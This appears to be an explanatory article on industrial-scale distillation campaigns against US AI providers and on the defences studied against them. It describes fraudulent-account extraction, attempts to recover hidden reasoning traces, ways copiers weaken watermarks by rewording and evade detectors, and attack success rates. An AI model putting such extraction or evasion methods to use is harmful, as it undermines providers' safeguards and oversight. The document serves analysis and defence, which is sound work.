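In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's quoted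 training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

OpenAI disclosed another case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI traced related prompts to more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to the same group.

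Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* also covers a report that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days.

### From collected responses to finished models

A provider can directly observe how many requests arrived, which accounts sent them and what the prompts contained. It has to infer who controlled the accounts, from evidence that outsiders mostly can't examine. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more for security reasons. The 16,000 requests were attempts, which OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful".

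Any later use of the responses would have happened on someone else's computers. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it gives the model's release date as 16 July, eight days before the peak. The data collected on the two busiest days therefore can't have gone into the version released that day. Data from the low-volume requests of early July could have, though there was very little time left for training.

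The agencies link particular target models to particular models trained on their output. For example, they write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of their other links are hard to follow. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have used its output without access to a restricted service.

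Tests of the accused firms' models measure their abilities but can't establish whether those abilities came from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 on 41 browser vulnerabilities. It averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models. It never gained full control of the attacked program, while the US models did so on 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the US models. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since a copy can lack the depth of its original. But a model trained without distillation could perform the same, for instance because its developer had less computing power.

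The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. This is the danger OpenAI warns about, but it doesn't require distillation either, because any developer can release a model with weak safeguards.

### Denials and the question of double standards

China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to "contain" Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed attempts to extract reasoning, but didn't show that Kimi K3 had come from those attempts.

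Another objection is that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. Tom's Hardware points to pirated books and scraped articles in the training data of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, Chinese companies aren't the only ones that learn from a rival's output, although using a model its developer has published differs from using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach one its developer sells.

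The objection weakens the companies' moral claim to their models' output, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened and little on the concern about safeguards. Distillation is ordinary practice, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) stresses. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller models, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. The dispute is about permission, since surrogates trained with or without it learn from the same kind of data.

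The accusations have led to threats to sanction Chinese companies. But Brockman argues that technology can also solve the problem, in Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

### Responses that teach less

One technical approach is for the service to change its responses so that a surrogate learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and co-authors, shifts the choice of the next token towards tokens that would increase a surrogate's loss on later tasks. Diao and colleagues object that such changes also lower the quality of the text honest customers receive.

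Liu and colleagues tested this method (ADS) and two others, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. ADS weakened the copies made by QEDKS but had little effect on those made by SeqKD or SODA. DOGe's results were similarly mixed. Trace Rewriting lowered the copies' performance more consistently, but only modestly. A provider can't know in advance which attack it will face, so a defence that works against only some attacks is of limited value.

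Even these results may be too favourable. Researchers usually test such defences right after fine-tuning, but Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences which looked effective at that stage failed once the attacker added reinforcement learning. They expect any defence to fail if the responses still contain enough information to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. They think defences that act on a whole batch of responses might do better.

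Diao and colleagues' method, lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), works across many responses in this way and leaves the quality of each one unchanged. A language model's choice of tokens depends on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Normally, every response gets its own seed. Under LADS, the seed depends on the topic of the prompt and on how often the customer's account has asked about that topic before. If two customers ask about the same theorem for the first time, they share a seed and will get much the same response. A customer who asks twice gets two different seeds and therefore two independent responses, as with normal sampling.

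An honest customer with one account notices nothing, but someone who collects responses through many accounts gets much less variety than they would expect from the number of requests. In the simplest case, every account sends the same prompt, and they all get the same first response, the same second response, and so on. If each of $K$ accounts makes $T$ requests, the copier collects $KT$ responses but only $T$ different ones.

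The generalisation gap is the difference between a surrogate's loss on the responses it trained on and its loss on new ones. For many kinds of model, statistical theory limits it to a constant $C$ divided by the square root of the number of independent examples:

$$\text{without LADS: }\frac{C}{\sqrt{KT}},\qquad\text{with LADS: }\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

With 50 accounts and 200 requests from each, the limit rises from $0.01C$ to about $0.07C$, a factor of $\sqrt{50}\approx7$. To bring the limit back down to $0.01C$, each account would have to send 50 times as many requests, which would make the account easier to detect.

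Real copiers send many different prompts. Responses on different topics don't share seeds, so the protection should weaken as the copied task covers more topics. Diao and colleagues tested the full method on image generators and on a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights, from which three much smaller models learned mathematics and coding. They report that the method made the surrogates substantially worse.

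### Marks that the surrogate should inherit

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A common text watermark uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and the service chooses those tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A surrogate trained on enough of this text may also choose them more often.

Suppose half of all tokens would be preferred ones by chance. In 1,000 tokens from an unrelated model, we would expect about 500 preferred tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\cdot0.5\cdot0.5}\approx15.8$. A suspect model that produces 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above the expected count. If the tokens were independent, chance alone would give a count at least this high less than once in 10,000 tries.

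In the benchmark, such signals often didn't survive the surrogate's training. Under Radioactivity, a test for traces of a watermark like this one, a surrogate trained on marked text sometimes looked less suspicious than one trained on unmarked text. ADFP, which adds a fingerprint as the target generates text, often left no signal. GINSEW, which hides a wave pattern in the choice of tokens, gave its clearest result against QEDKS. DuFFin compares the suspect model's answers to diagnostic questions with the target's, without planting a mark. It didn't consistently rank copies above unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it could accuse the wrong company.

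Liu and colleagues also had software reword the marked responses before training SeqKD surrogates on them. This weakened the Radioactivity signal, but it also made the surrogate less accurate and less similar to the target. Without rewording, the surrogate was 58.05% accurate and its similarity to the target was 0.377. With rewording, accuracy fell to 56.05% or 48.62%, and similarity to 0.173 or 0.088, depending on the method. A copier who cares only about accuracy might accept the smaller loss of two percentage points.

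### Watching the accounts

Detectors struggle with queries that resemble honest ones, as PRADA did with ordinary photographs. Two of the benchmark's detectors, MMD and SEAT, recognised the follow-up questions generated by QEDKS, but they could hardly distinguish SeqKD's prompts from honest traffic, because those prompts came from datasets similar to honest users' questions. SeqKD also produced one of the most accurate copies.

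Besides the wording of prompts, providers can look at when accounts were created and how they behave together. OpenAI reports that every week it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts belonging to distillation campaigns. It also shares signs of such campaigns with other developers, which can help because a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each of them. The three US agencies recommend the same kind of cooperation, along with closer monitoring of usage.

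The agencies also advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. A customer whom the detector wrongly flags would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) makes the more general point that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

### Protecting the hidden reasoning

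OpenAI has concentrated on protecting the reasoning traces, which it can withhold while still giving the answer. It trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract the reasoning, but still to explain their answers to people who ask. Separate classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs. In GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, the system also ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

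OpenAI tested these changes with automated attackers that adapted to the system's replies. Six models served as attackers, according to OKDIARIO, and the table gives their average success rate.

| Reasoning the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

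Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the same figures. At the success rates in the first row, the 16,000 requests of the July peak would give a copier about 8,600 traces from the older system and 32 from the newer one. OpenAI ran the test itself, and outside attackers might find approaches that its automated attackers missed. Still, the fall is far larger than any effect that Liu and colleagues describe for defences that alter responses.

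The test measures how well the traces stay hidden, which is a different matter from how well a surrogate can do without them.
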